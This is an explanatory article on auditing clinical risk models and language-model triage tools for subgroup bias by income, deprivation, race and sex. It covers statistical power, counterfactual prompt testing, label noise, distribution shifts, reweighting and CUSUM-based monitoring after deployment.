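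In the Korean study, the difference in C-statistic between Medical Aid and ordinary insurance has a p-value of about 0.009, judging by the published intervals. That looks convincing by itself, but Lee and Jun split their patients by six characteristics, and the p-value narrowly misses the threshold of 0.0083 that comes from dividing 0.05 by six. They call the difference a hypothesis rather than a confirmed disparity, which seems right.

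Correcting for multiple comparisons makes small groups even harder to audit. With 20 comparisons and the Bonferroni correction, detecting the gap between 30% and 35% takes about 2,610 cases in each group instead of 1,370. A missed gap can harm patients for years, while a false alarm leads to some further checking, so there is a good case for correcting less strictly in an audit than in a drug trial. An auditor can also name one or two main comparisons in advance and treat the rest as leads to follow up.

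Some audits report only the largest gap between any two groups, as Hartlage and colleagues did for four groups of addresses. On average, this gap grows with the number of groups even if the model's true error rate is the same in all of them. With 50 cases in each group and a true false negative rate of 30% everywhere, the largest gap averages about 7 percentage points with two groups, 13 with four and 20 with ten.

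Splitting patients by one characteristic at a time can also hide a gap. Suppose a model misses 40% of cases among deprived women and affluent men, and 20% among deprived men and affluent women. If the four groups have equally many cases, the false negative rate is 30% for women, men, deprived patients and affluent patients, so the gap appears only when patients are split by sex and deprivation together. For this reason, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, looked at sex and race jointly when they tested language models on emergency triage.

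Subgroups quickly become small when characteristics are combined. Five levels of deprivation, two sexes, four racial groups and three age bands make 120 groups. An audit with 3,000 cases would have an average of 25 in each, with a confidence interval of ±18 percentage points.

Pooled estimates are a compromise. They pull each group's rate towards the overall rate, and they pull small groups the most:

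pooled estimate = w × group's own rate + (1 − w) × overall rate

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here, s is the standard error of the group's own rate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups, which the auditor estimates from all the groups together. Suppose the overall false negative rate is 30% and τ is 5 points. A group with 25 cases and an observed rate of 48% has a standard error of about 9 points, so w is 0.23 and the pooled estimate is 34%. With 500 cases and the same observed rate, w would be 0.86 and the estimate 45%.

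On average, pooling makes estimates more accurate and prevents alarms over a handful of patients. But if the model really misses 48% of cases in that small group, the pooled rate hides most of the problem. An audit that uses pooling should therefore report the raw rate and the number of cases next to the pooled rate.

### How seldom anyone reports these measures

*Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) reviewed 45 highly cited papers on prediction models, 23 for cardiovascular disease and 22 for COVID-19. None reported a fairness metric. The reviewers had expected the COVID-19 papers to do better, since the metrics were already well known when that work began.

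The figure of zero depends partly on how the reviewers defined a fairness metric. Their six metrics include equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity, but not calibration within groups, so a paper that checked calibration by deprivation, as the Scottish researchers did, would apparently still have counted as reporting none. The reviewers say that comparing model performance across groups, for instance by C-statistic, was fairly common. Their search also dates from November 2023 and covered only widely cited papers in prominent journals, so newer and less prominent work may differ.

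The reviewers blame a lack of diverse data and uncertainty about which metric to use. In 13 of the 14 cardiovascular papers with data on race or ethnicity, more than half of the participants came from a single group.

### Changing one fact about the patient

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a description of a case and recommend tests or treatment. Auditors can test these models without outcome data by changing a single social detail in a case, such as the patient's income, and asking for advice again. The symptoms are identical, so a systematic difference in the advice comes from that detail.

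*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine language models on 500 emergency department cases written by another model. Each case had 23 versions with different social descriptions and one control version with none. The nine models answered four questions about every version, on urgency, further tests, treatment and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment, which produced 432,000 answers.

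Together, the nine models recommended advanced tests such as CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients than for the control (p < 0.001), and less often for low-income patients (p = 0.013). In the model with the largest reported effect, a high income raised the testing score by 0.22 on a scale from 0 (no tests) to 3 (advanced scans). The effects on urgency were tiny. The largest differences were in recommendations for mental health assessments. GPT-4o, for example, was 73% more likely to recommend one for a homeless patient than for the control.

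*Nature Medicine* published a larger version of the study in 2025, with 1,000 cases in 32 versions and more than 1.7 million answers. Half of the cases were real, according to TechTarget. The finding that high-income patients got more scans remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* tested ten models on digestive complaints. The odds that a model recommended a mental health assessment were 1.49 times as high for low-income patients as for the control and 1.48 times as high for unemployed patients, again after correction.

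A changed answer isn't always wrong. A doctor might reasonably keep a homeless patient in hospital overnight but discharge the same patient if they had a home to recover in. Ordering fewer scans because a patient is poor is much harder to defend. It helps to decide in advance which differences a clinician could justify, as *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does in the protocol for its testing software.

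### Separating bias from randomness

Language models also change their answers when the input stays the same, because they choose their words partly at random. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 invented cases ten times each without changing anything. The model's decision differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs, a rate they call the instability floor. The rate ranged from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a question for which the model had no criteria. Across six models, it ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

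Audits often report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the decision changes along with the social detail. Part of the flip rate is just the floor. For a yes-or-no decision on one case:

expected flip rate = average floor of the two versions + (difference in probability)²

Suppose a model recommends a scan 50% of the time if the patient is rich and 40% of the time if the patient is poor. Two independent runs on the same patient would disagree 50% of the time if the patient is rich and 48% of the time if the patient is poor, an average of 49%. Comparing a rich run with a poor run adds only 0.1², or one percentage point, for a disagreement rate of 50%. That would look like noise, although the model recommends 20% fewer scans for poor patients.

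The flip rate doesn't show whether the flips favor one version. In about 300 of 1,000 such pairs, only the rich version would get the scan, and in about 200, only the poor version would. Without bias, the two numbers would be about equal. McNemar's test checks whether the imbalance is larger than expected by chance, and it needs only one run of each version if there are enough separate cases.

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) shows this contrast for gender rather than income. It changed the patient's gender and name in emergency triage cases and tested five models. Nemotron-3-Super changed its decision in 43% to 45% of cases, depending on the patient's race, but the changes went almost equally in both directions. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its decision in only 11% to 15% of cases, but those changes gave the woman the less urgent category about two to three times as often as the man. Comparing only how often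 decisions changed would wrongly suggest that Nemotron was the more biased model.

*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) changed only the patient's race in 120 real emergency cases. Five models changed their triage decision in 6.2% to 10.6% of readings. The direction of the changes was consistent, although their frequency alone could easily be noise. Llama, for instance, rated the Black version as more urgent 99 times and the white version 11 times. These counts overstate the evidence because the researchers ran each case 12 times per model, so the readings are not independent. The effect is also small, with an average gap of at most 0.07 of a level on the five-level triage scale when the models worked in teams.

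In the teams, several copies of a model discussed each case before agreeing on a decision. The bias kept the same direction in all 20 combinations of model and team structure. The gap didn't change when the final step was told to be fair or when every mention of race was deleted from its input, because the triage levels and test orders in the earlier answers already reflected the bias. An auditor therefore has to run the whole system once for each version of the patient and compare the final decisions.

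### Testing changed details against real outcomes

Changing a detail in a patient's record, such as income, shows whether a model's output depends on it, but not whether the model misses cases more often among poor patients. A model could make no use of income and still miss more of these cases because poor patients' notes are shorter. When changing the detail does change the model's advice, the new advice may be closer to what the patient needed.

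Philip Jarrett and colleagues combined the two kinds of audit, using records from emergency departments at Stanford and in Boston. They paired patients who looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated, and asked three open-source language models which to see first. With clinical information alone, the models performed well above chance, according to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026). The researchers then added one detail at a time and counted how often the models switched away from the patient who got worse.

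*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that adding insurance status, race or language caused no consistent harm across the 221,556 comparisons. But describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department moved the choice the wrong way in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. "Active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" had a worse effect than "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy", and across all such pairs of phrases the stigmatising version was worse by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

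Frequent emergency visits often indicate poor access to a regular doctor. An audit that changes only the insurance label could therefore pass a model that still gives poorer patients lower priority. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tests 32 such indirect details, each in a favourable and an unfavourable wording.

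## What a gap between subgroups does and does not show

Hospitals use models that predict readmission within 30 days to decide which patients get extra help after discharge. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024) audited several common models on 10.6 million adult discharges in Maryland and Florida between 2016 and 2019. The study compared patients from ZIP codes in their state's lowest income quarter with everyone else.

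The LACE index, one of the models, gives points for a long stay, an emergency admission, other illnesses and recent emergency visits. A patient with 10 or more points counts as high-risk. The other models were the HOSPITAL score, without its two blood tests, and Medicare's readmission measure, which the researchers ran once with its published weights and once with refitted ones. Each cell in the table gives the rate for low-income patients, then the rate for other patients.

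| | Maryland, false negative rate | Maryland, false positive rate | Florida, false negative rate | Florida, false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE | 65% / 71% | 15% / 11% | 64% / 70% | 16% / 12% |
| HOSPITAL | 69% / 75% | 12% / 10% | 64% / 71% | 14% / 11% |
| Medicare, published weights | 26% / 32% | 51% / 45% | 38% / 44% | 40% / 35% |
| Medicare, refitted weights | 27% / 30% | 35% / 31% | 35% / 40% | 34% / 31% |

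At face value, the models favour low-income patients. They miss a smaller share of the low-income patients who are readmitted and flag a larger share of those who aren't, so if a flag brings help, low-income patients get more of it whether or not they are readmitted. Yet the overall share of wrong predictions was higher for them (21% against 17% under LACE in Maryland), because patients who aren't readmitted greatly outnumber those who are, and the extra false flags outweigh the fewer misses.

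Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they doubt the gap should be taken at face value. The low-income patients in Maryland had more long-term illnesses, stayed longer (5.2 days against 4.7) and were readmitted more often (12.7% against 10.6%). They suggest that some of the "false positives" needed to return but put off care, or went to a hospital in another state, which the databases don't cover. The better-off patients may have a higher false negative rate because they use more care than they need and return even when their risk is low. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, which shares several authors with the audit, makes the point that readmission measures use of care, not need for it.

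Low-income patients in Maryland also went to major teaching hospitals twice as often (27% versus 13%). If those hospitals are better at preventing readmissions, some flagged patients avoided readmission because of the care they received. The researchers worry that a hospital could see the false positives as wasted effort and take help away from its sicker patients.

### How missing outcomes distort an audit

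Unrecorded cases can change a model's measured error rates. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people each have 100 true cases. In each group, the model flags 80 of those cases and 90 people who are not cases, so its true error rates are the same for both. Clinics record 90% of the cases in one group and 60% in the other, and flagged and unflagged cases within a group are equally likely to be recorded.

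| | 90% on record | 60% on record | Truth in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 90 | 60 | 100 |
| Cases flagged | 72 | 48 | 80 |
| Other people flagged | 98 | 122 | 90 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 10.8% | 13.0% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 42% | 28% | 47% |

Every flagged case that nobody recorded counts as a false alarm. The model's flags therefore look less accurate in the group with more unrecorded cases, although they are equally accurate in both groups. The false negative rate stays correct because the recorded cases are a fair sample of all cases.

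That last result depends on flagging and recording being unrelated. Patients whom a clinic already knows well may be more likely both to be flagged and to have their illness recorded. Suppose clinics record 52 of the 80 flagged cases in the second group but only 8 of the 20 unflagged ones. The total is still 60, but the false negative rate now appears to be 13%, and the model seems to work better for the group with poorer records.

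*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) extends the argument in response to *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. The models in that 2021 study wrongly classified X-rays as normal more often in underserved groups. The study's test images came from the same datasets as its training images, so any systematic fault in the labels affected both.

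The two groups above illustrate their point. A perfect model would flag all 100 true cases in each group. Judged against the records, its false positive rate would be 1.1% in the first group and 4.3% in the second, so an auditor would see a gap. A model that had learned the faulty records would flag only the 90 and 60 recorded cases. An auditor using the same records would find no errors, although the model misses 10% of ill people in the first group and 40% in the second.

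Bernhardt and colleagues argue that the study could not show whether the X-ray models were fair. The groups also differed in the share of X-rays that were normal, from 7% among white women over 40 in one dataset to 21% among Black women under 40, and the software that extracted the labels from radiologists' reports made quite a few mistakes.

*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) gives the general result that equal error rates on faulty labels can hide unequal error rates on the true outcome. If the labels are wrong equally often in every group, however, equal false negative and false positive rates on the recorded labels do guarantee equal false negative rates on the true outcome. Auditors of deprived groups can seldom assume that labels are wrong equally often, since unequal recording is usually the reason for the audit.

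A model trained on faulty labels doesn't always learn the fault. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment on medical images in which researchers relabelled 25% of the ill people in one group as healthy. They trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, then tested all of them on correct labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly where the images revealed a person's group with an AUC below 0.9. Above that level, the harm to the mislabelled group grew as the groups became easier to tell apart. Chest X-rays would fall below that level for insurance type, which they reveal with an AUC of about 0.70. A model with deprivation among its inputs would be above it, because it can tell deprivation groups apart perfectly.

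An audit that finds no gap is therefore ambiguous too. *KAISEN* (2026), which tests an auditing method on synthetic data, gives three possible reasons for this result: there is no disparity, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect anything. The audit's output is the same in each case. Faulty test labels can also produce this result.

### How many cases would have to be missing

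Auditors can test how sensitive their conclusions are to label error. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, propose assuming different amounts of error in each group and seeing when the conclusion changes. They developed the method for criminal justice, where courts want to predict new offences but the data record arrests. In two real datasets, even small label errors could call an audit's conclusions into question.

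The same kind of calculation is possible for LACE in Maryland. Of every 1,000 low-income discharges, about 127 led to a recorded readmission, and LACE flagged about 131 of the other 873, a false positive rate of 15%. The rate for better-off patients was 11%. Suppose that some of the 873 were unrecorded cases, and that LACE flagged them at the same 35% rate as recorded cases. Lowering the low-income rate to 11% would then take about 145 unrecorded cases, more than the 127 on record. If LACE had flagged every unrecorded case, 39 would be enough. Both figures assume that the better-off group has no unrecorded cases.

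Needless readmissions would also have to be common to explain the gap in false negative rates. Of every 1,000 discharges in the better-off group, about 106 led to a readmission. For that group's false negative rate to fall from 71% to 65%, about 18 of the 106 would have to be needless, all among patients LACE had not flagged. Missing and needless readmissions may well explain part of the gaps, but probably not all.

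Both gaps have a simpler explanation. Low-income patients stayed longer and had more illnesses, so more of them reached 10 points (17.6% against 12.9%). When a group has higher scores overall, the model misses fewer of its members who are readmitted and flags more of those who are not. The published rates imply that a flag indicated about the same risk in both groups, since about 25% of flagged low-income patients were readmitted, compared with 24% of other flagged patients. Among patients without a flag, the readmission rate was slightly higher in the low-income group (10.0% against 8.6%), so LACE did not flag low-income patients more readily than others at similar risk.

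Medicare's measure may even have underestimated the risk for low-income patients. With its published weights, the average prediction in Maryland was 10.7% for low-income patients and 10.4% for others, while the readmission rates differed by two percentage points. The comparison is rough because the measure covered only medical patients and the readmission rates cover all discharges.

*Supporting long-term condition management* found the same pattern in Scotland as in the American audit. A model of readmission within 90 days flagged more people in deprived areas and caught more of their readmissions, and the difference grew as the threshold rose. Patients in Scotland don't pay for hospital care, so unaffordable care isn't needed to explain the pattern.

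### Gaps that the best possible model would still have

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, work out the general conditions under which error rates differ between groups even though the labels are correct and the model is the best possible. Such a model gives each patient the true risk among people with the same recorded characteristics. Pfohl and colleagues then describe several ways two groups can differ and ask which equalities between the groups the model must satisfy in each case.

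In a covariate shift, the groups have different characteristics, but people with the same characteristics have the same risk. The earlier model is an example. It gave everyone a correct risk of 30% or 5%, but missed 10% of cases among deprived people and 40% among affluent people. Adding deprivation to such a model does not change its predictions, because they are already correct.

In an outcome shift, the groups have the same measured characteristics, but people with the same characteristics face different risks depending on their group because of something nobody measured, such as damp housing. In this invented example, each group has 500 people with a risk factor and 500 without it, and staff flag everyone with the risk factor.

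| | Deprived group | Affluent group |
|---|---|---|
| With the factor, flagged | 150 of 500 have the outcome (30%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Without it, not flagged | 50 of 500 (10%) | 20 of 500 (4%) |
| False negative rate | 25% | 17% |

A model without deprivation predicts 25% for everyone with the factor and 7% for everyone else, which is too low for deprived people and too high for affluent ones. Adding deprivation corrects all four predictions. But if staff act on a risk of 15% or more, they flag the same people as before, and the false negative rates stay at 25% and 17%. An auditor who looked only at error rates would see no improvement.

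In a label shift, the illness causes the characteristics, as an infection causes a fever. The illness is more common in one group but looks the same in both. Suppose 20% of deprived people and 10% of affluent people are ill, the two groups are the same size, and a test detects 80% of ill people and wrongly gives a positive result for 10% of healthy ones. A model that uses only the test result has equal error rates in the two groups, but it predicts a risk of 59% for everyone who tests positive, when the true risks are 67% for deprived people and 47% for affluent people. A model that also uses deprivation predicts both risks correctly. If staff act on risks above 50%, the second model leads them to flag the deprived people who test positive and none of the affluent ones. Its false negative rates are therefore 20% and 100%, while the less accurate model has a rate of 20% in both groups.

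In a presentation shift, the illness is equally common in both groups but looks different in each, perhaps because one group sees a doctor later. The table sums up what the best possible model guarantees.

| Difference between the groups | Equal calibration | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes | No |
| Outcome shift | Only if the model uses the group | No |
| Label shift | Only if the model uses the group | Only if the model does not use the group |
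| Presentation shift | Only if the model uses the group | No |

"No" means that equality is not guaranteed, though it could still occur by chance. Equal calibration is the more useful check here, because a model that uses group membership as an input can always achieve it. Real groups usually differ in several of these ways at once.

The table assumes that the data represent the people the model will serve, but under selection bias some of those people are missing. If who is missing depends only on the recorded characteristics or the group, the best model that uses the group stays calibrated. If ill people are missing more often than healthy ones, the predictions are wrong, by the same amount in both groups if the shortfall of ill people is the same in both, and by different amounts otherwise.

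In one simulation by Pfohl and colleagues, the data include 80% of healthy people in both groups, but 50% of ill people in one group and 25% in the other. Someone with a true risk of 20% then appears to have a risk of 13.5% in the first group and 7.2% in the second. An audit on the same data would find both predictions perfectly calibrated. Detecting the error would require information on people outside the data.

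Scotland's SPARRA score is well calibrated in everyday use but has unequal errors. General practitioners use it to find patients at risk of an emergency admission within a year, and the health service calculates it for about 80% of the population. Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, examined the scores of 4.3 million people. Predicted and observed risks agreed well in both the most and the least deprived fifth of areas. But at any threshold, the share of people above it who neither had an emergency admission nor died was larger in the least deprived fifth. They attribute such differences to the spread of scores, since more people in deprived areas score far above the threshold rather than just over it.

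### Comparing like with like

If a gap arises only because the groups contain different mixes of patients, it should disappear when an auditor compares similar patients. Pfohl and colleagues do this by reweighting. To examine the deprived group, the auditor takes the whole population and gives each person this weight:

weight = P(deprived | V)

V is the control variable, the thing on which patients should be alike, and the weight is the chance that a person with that value of V is deprived. The weighted population then has the same mix as the deprived group. The auditor calculates the model's error rate in it and compares the two:

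T = error rate in the deprived group − error rate in the weighted population

In the example with risks of 30% and 5%, the model misses 20% of cases in the whole population but 10% in the deprived group. Of the 800 people at 30% risk, 600 are deprived, so all 800 get a weight of 0.75. Of the 1,200 people at 5% risk, 400 are deprived, so all 1,200 get a weight of 0.33. The weighted population has 600 people at high risk and 400 at low risk. Its false negative rate is 10%, the same as in the deprived group, so T is zero and the mix of risks explains the whole gap.

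In the damp-housing example, the two groups already have the same mix, so everyone's weight is 0.5 and weighting changes nothing. The false negative rate is 25% in the deprived group and 22% in the weighted population. Because a three-point gap remains, the auditor can conclude that the risk factor doesn't explain it and that the groups differ in some other way.

The meaning of the test depends on V, the variable controlled for. Controlling for the patients' characteristics removes the gap under a covariate shift. Controlling for the true outcome removes it under a label shift, if the model doesn't use group membership. Controlling for the predicted risk tests whether the predictions are equally well calibrated across subgroups.

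A T of zero does not show that the model is good. Suppose a model predicts badly for people with several illnesses, most of whom are poor. Affluent people with several illnesses get equally bad predictions, so the weighted comparison shows no difference. Pfohl and colleagues warn about this problem and about groups that hardly overlap. Lack of overlap is a serious problem for deprivation. If V includes the ZIP code and the auditor defines deprivation by ZIP code, every weight is 0 or 1. The auditor then compares the deprived group with itself, so T is zero for any model.

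Pfohl and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where the results mostly matched the theory, and on census survey records from California, with people grouped by race and ethnicity. One model predicted whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 (about 950,000 people), and another whether someone with an income below $30,000 had public health insurance (about 729,000 people). For insurance, adding race improved the predictions for nearly every group, and the recorded characteristics generally did not explain the gaps between groups. For income, adding race helped less, and the characteristics explained more of the gaps.

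The smallest group in the income data had 8,910 people, and the model was miscalibrated for them. Fitting a separate model for each group corrected this, but adding race as a predictor did not. The experiment shows that the method can distinguish two situations, but not that it identifies the right cause, because the data are not medical and nobody knows what causes the differences between groups.

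Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, made a similar comparison with medical records. Their model predicts which surgical patients in Michigan will still be filling opioid prescriptions three to six months after surgery. Its AUC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for white patients, although Black patients made up less than 5% of the cohort. They matched each Black patient in the test data with one or two similar white patients, using characteristics such as age, pain, other illnesses and neighbourhood education level. The AUC for the matched white patients was 0.88 or 0.89.

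They explain that risk varied more among Black patients, and a model can more easily rank people whose risks are far apart. The higher AUC therefore did not mean that Black patients fared better, and more of them became persistent users (26% against 20%). But matching closed less than half of the gap. The rest was no longer statistically significant, partly because the matched groups were much smaller.

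### Whether an explanation excuses the gap

A hospital could use any of these explanations to justify keeping a harmful model. A deprived patient whom the model misses goes without help whether the cause is covariate shift, a faulty label or carelessness. Bernhardt and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that the cause still matters, because biased test labels make it impossible to tell whether the model is the problem, and because different causes need different remedies. Developers can deal with a different mix of patients by resampling, reweighting or setting new thresholds. If one group's illnesses are mislabelled, the only reliable remedy is to relabel the data.

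The reply is right about remedies, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The fact that a gap cannot prove bias does not show that patients are safe. If the labels are too poor to audit a model, they are also too poor to justify using it for decisions where missed cases cause serious harm. Glocker also works part-time for two medical technology companies, which doesn't make the reply's argument wrong but is a reason to examine its implications.

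A gap between subgroups can still be unjust after it has been explained. Suppose a model misses 40% of cases among patients with sparse records and 10% among patients with full ones, whatever their income. If 70% of poor patients with the illness have sparse records, against 20% of affluent ones, the model misses 31% of cases in the poor group and 16% in the affluent group. An auditor who compares only patients with equally complete records will find no gap. But the model still misses poor patients about twice as often, because more of them have sparse records, which the health system could fix.

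The control variables therefore need the same scrutiny as the model. Age is usually a fair control, since no clinic can change it. The number of recorded diagnoses or earlier visits is a poor control because it partly reflects the access to care that the auditor is trying to examine. Publishing the raw gap next to the adjusted one lets readers see both the size of the harm and its likely cause.

Thoma and colleagues go further and advise against changing SPARRA to equalise its errors, because this would make the score worse at predicting admissions with little benefit, in their view, to the population. Good calibration supports this advice, because a practitioner who wants to find the people most likely to have an emergency should use one threshold for everyone. But they did not study how practitioners use the scores, and they say they therefore cannot identify disadvantaged groups or unfairness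 in care. Their advice holds for the score's accuracy, but it remains unclear whether help reaches the people who would gain most from it.

Pfohl and colleagues similarly limit their analysis to settings where accurate prediction for every group serves fairness and outcomes are recorded without bias, and they caution against assuming that either condition holds.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

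More analysis of the same records seldom settles which explanation is right, but new information about the patients can. Ladhania and colleagues acknowledge that matching can't rule out faulty labels. Reweighting can't rule them out either.

The easiest step is often to choose a better outcome. Doctors record deaths more reliably than readmissions, and they do so even for patients who avoid hospital. SPARRA's outcome includes death as well as admission, so a death at home is not counted as a good result. For LACE, an auditor could follow the flagged patients who did not return within 30 days. If the low-income patients died or had a later emergency more often than better-off patients with the same score, that would suggest they had needed readmission. If the two groups did equally well, the flags were probably ordinary false alarms.

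Auditors can also examine the cases the model missed. Thoma and colleagues listed the causes of emergency admission or death among people with a SPARRA score below 10%. In the most deprived fifth, injuries and other external causes, which include accidents, assault and self-harm, made up a larger share of these missed cases than of all admissions. Hospital and prescription records give little basis for predicting an accident, so for accidents the gap is not a failure to recognise illness. Self-harm is less clear-cut, since it often has warning signs that a doctor might know about.

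In a chart review, clinicians read patients' notes and decide whether each one had the illness, ideally without knowing the model's score. In the example with 90% and 60% recording, 8 of the 98 apparent false alarms in the first group are real cases, as are 32 of the 122 in the second. At these rates, reviewing 100 such charts from each group would turn up about 8 real cases in the first and 26 in the second, a difference large enough to show that the labels are at fault. Unrecorded cases are much rarer among unflagged patients, about 1 in 100 charts even in the second group, so checking the false negative rate requires reviewing far more charts.

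Because reviewers' time is expensive, *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) proposes combining a small set of expert labels with the many records nobody has reviewed, to estimate the gaps more precisely without more reviewing. The method still depends on what is in the notes, so it can use illnesses that a doctor described and nobody coded, but it misses those that no doctor saw.

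Linked records can show care that patients received elsewhere. Wang and colleagues note that many Maryland patients go to hospitals in neighbouring states, so data from those states would show how many "false positives" returned to a hospital there, and whether low-income patients did so more often. The Michigan researchers took their outcome from the state's prescription monitoring database, which includes prescriptions filled outside a single hospital's pharmacy, but they had to exclude patients from outside Michigan because the database covers only that state. Linking records cannot add care that never took place, and a person who couldn't get a prescription looks the same in the Michigan database as a person who didn't need one.

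Unsuspected illness shows up only when people are tested regardless of their symptoms, history or score. UK Biobank's blood tests came close to this, but only for volunteers. A health system could instead offer the test to a random sample of each group. If 10% of people are ill, 1,000 tests per group would find about 100 cases, enough to measure a false negative rate of 20% to within about 8 percentage points. Testing a larger share of high-scoring patients, and correcting for this with weights, would find more cases for the same money, but fewer of the cases the model misses. People who decline the test would remain a problem, especially if poorer people decline more often.

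The closest available check on whether patients should have gone back to hospital is to phone a random sample of them 30 days after discharge and ask whether they needed care and didn't get it, because no blood test can show this.

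## Monitoring subgroups after a model is in use

An audit measures a model's errors over one past period, but patients, coding and treatments change while the model stays in use. For example, if a clinic in a poor district joins a hospital's records system and brings its own coding habits, the model may miss far more cases in that district than before. Its overall accuracy would hardly change because the new patients are few. To notice and respond to such a problem, the hospital has to repeat the audit on a schedule and decide beforehand which results will require action.

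### The parts of a monitoring system

Monitoring requires a log of every patient's score, the date, and whether staff flagged the patient. An analyst joins the log to socioeconomic data, usually insurance type from the billing record and a deprivation index from the address. The log should record these values as of the day of the prediction. If a woman is privately insured when the model scores her, then falls ill, loses her job and enrols in Medicaid, an analyst who looks up her insurance a year later will wrongly count her as a Medicaid case. A new edition of an index also moves some patients into different groups, so the measured gap between groups can jump even though the model has not changed. It helps to run both editions side by side for a few months.

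*Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 7% of patients at UC Davis Health, a Californian health system, had no neighbourhood score because they had no usable address. These patients probably include people without a settled home, so they should be a separate group in the monitoring data.

Analysts must wait for outcomes before they can check a model's predictions. For a 30-day readmission model, the wait is perhaps two months after a discharge, once the claims have come in. The UC Davis model predicts hospital stays and emergency visits over the next 12 months, so its evaluators used patient data up to October 2021 and waited for outcomes until October 2022. A ten-year heart-risk score may be obsolete before its outcomes are complete.

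Outcome data can also arrive later for some subgroups than for others. If poor patients more often go to another hospital when they fall ill again, their readmissions take longer to appear in the records, and an analyst who counts too early will mistake some correct predictions of readmission for false alarms.

Hospitals also need figures that don't depend on outcomes, such as the share of each group that the model flags and the share of inputs that are missing. If the flagged share of deprived patients drops from 12% to 8% in a month, the hospital should find out why. The drop doesn't show whether the flags are right, but the hospital can see it without waiting for outcomes.

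A shorter time window reveals problems sooner but gives noisier estimates. *KAISEN*, an auditing method that its developers tested on synthetic data, uses windows of 1,200 patients. About 30% of them are uninsured or on Medicaid, and the simulated illnesses affect 17% to 38% of patients, which gives roughly 60 to 140 cases in that group per window. Real outcomes are often rarer. At UC Davis, 6.9% of patients in the least healthy quarter of neighbourhoods had an unplanned hospital stay within a year, so a window of 1,200 patients would contain about 20 cases from those neighbourhoods.

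As in a single audit, the statistic should match the decision. For sepsis alerts, *KAISEN* gives priority to the false negative rate but holds the total number of alarms fixed, because staff stop responding when there are too many. An analyst should also subtract the groups' rates in a fixed order and keep the sign, so that the difference shows which group is worse off.

Finally, one named person should respond to an alarm within days and have the power to switch the tool off, because a committee may meet only every month or two. That person should first rule out a fault in the data, such as a change of billing codes or a broken link to the address file. A committee can weigh the possible responses well, and at UC Davis the team reports its monitoring to one that covers the whole institution.

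### A cumulative-sum alarm

The simplest alarm goes off when a month's gap exceeds some limit, such as 10 points. It misses a gap that stays moderately high for a year. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the excess from month to month:

new sum = max(0, old sum + this month's gap − baseline gap − allowance)

The baseline is the average gap during a period when the model worked as expected. The allowance is a small excess that doesn't count toward the sum. The sum never falls below zero, so a run of good months can't offset later bad ones.

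Suppose the false negative rate is usually 5 percentage points higher for deprived patients than for affluent ones. The hospital chooses an allowance of 1 point and sets an alarm to go off whenever the sum exceeds 5 points.

| Month | Gap | Gap − 5 − 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | 6 (alarm) |

The alarm goes off in month four, although the gap stayed below 10 points every month. A steady gap of 7 points would set it off in month six. A steady gap of 6 points would never set it off, because the allowance cancels the excess.

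The rule detects only changes in performance. If the model has missed deprived patients more often than others since launch, that gap is part of the baseline and will not trigger the alarm. Auditors therefore have to decide at launch whether a 5-point gap is acceptable.

The example also assumes that the monthly gap is measured precisely. With a false negative rate near 30% and 50 cases a month in each group, the standard error of the gap is about 9 points. Even if nothing had changed, the first month alone would have a 26% chance of setting off the alarm. Statisticians therefore commonly set the alarm level at four or five standard deviations of the monthly gap. An alarm level of 5 points is five standard deviations only if each group has about 4,200 cases a month. A small hospital would need a much higher alarm level, a window of a year or more, or data pooled with other hospitals.

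### Stress tests on simulated patients

*KAISEN* measured how well such an alarm works in simulation, where the right answer is known. It simulated 16 diseases in three randomly generated cohorts, 48 runs in all, and tracked the error gap between Medicaid or uninsured patients and commercially insured ones. The gap is the larger of the differences in false negative and false positive rates. From the twentieth window on, the simulation made the model progressively worse at catching cases in the disadvantaged group. The alarm level was set at four, six or eight times the standard deviation of the gap over eight baseline windows, subject to a minimum.

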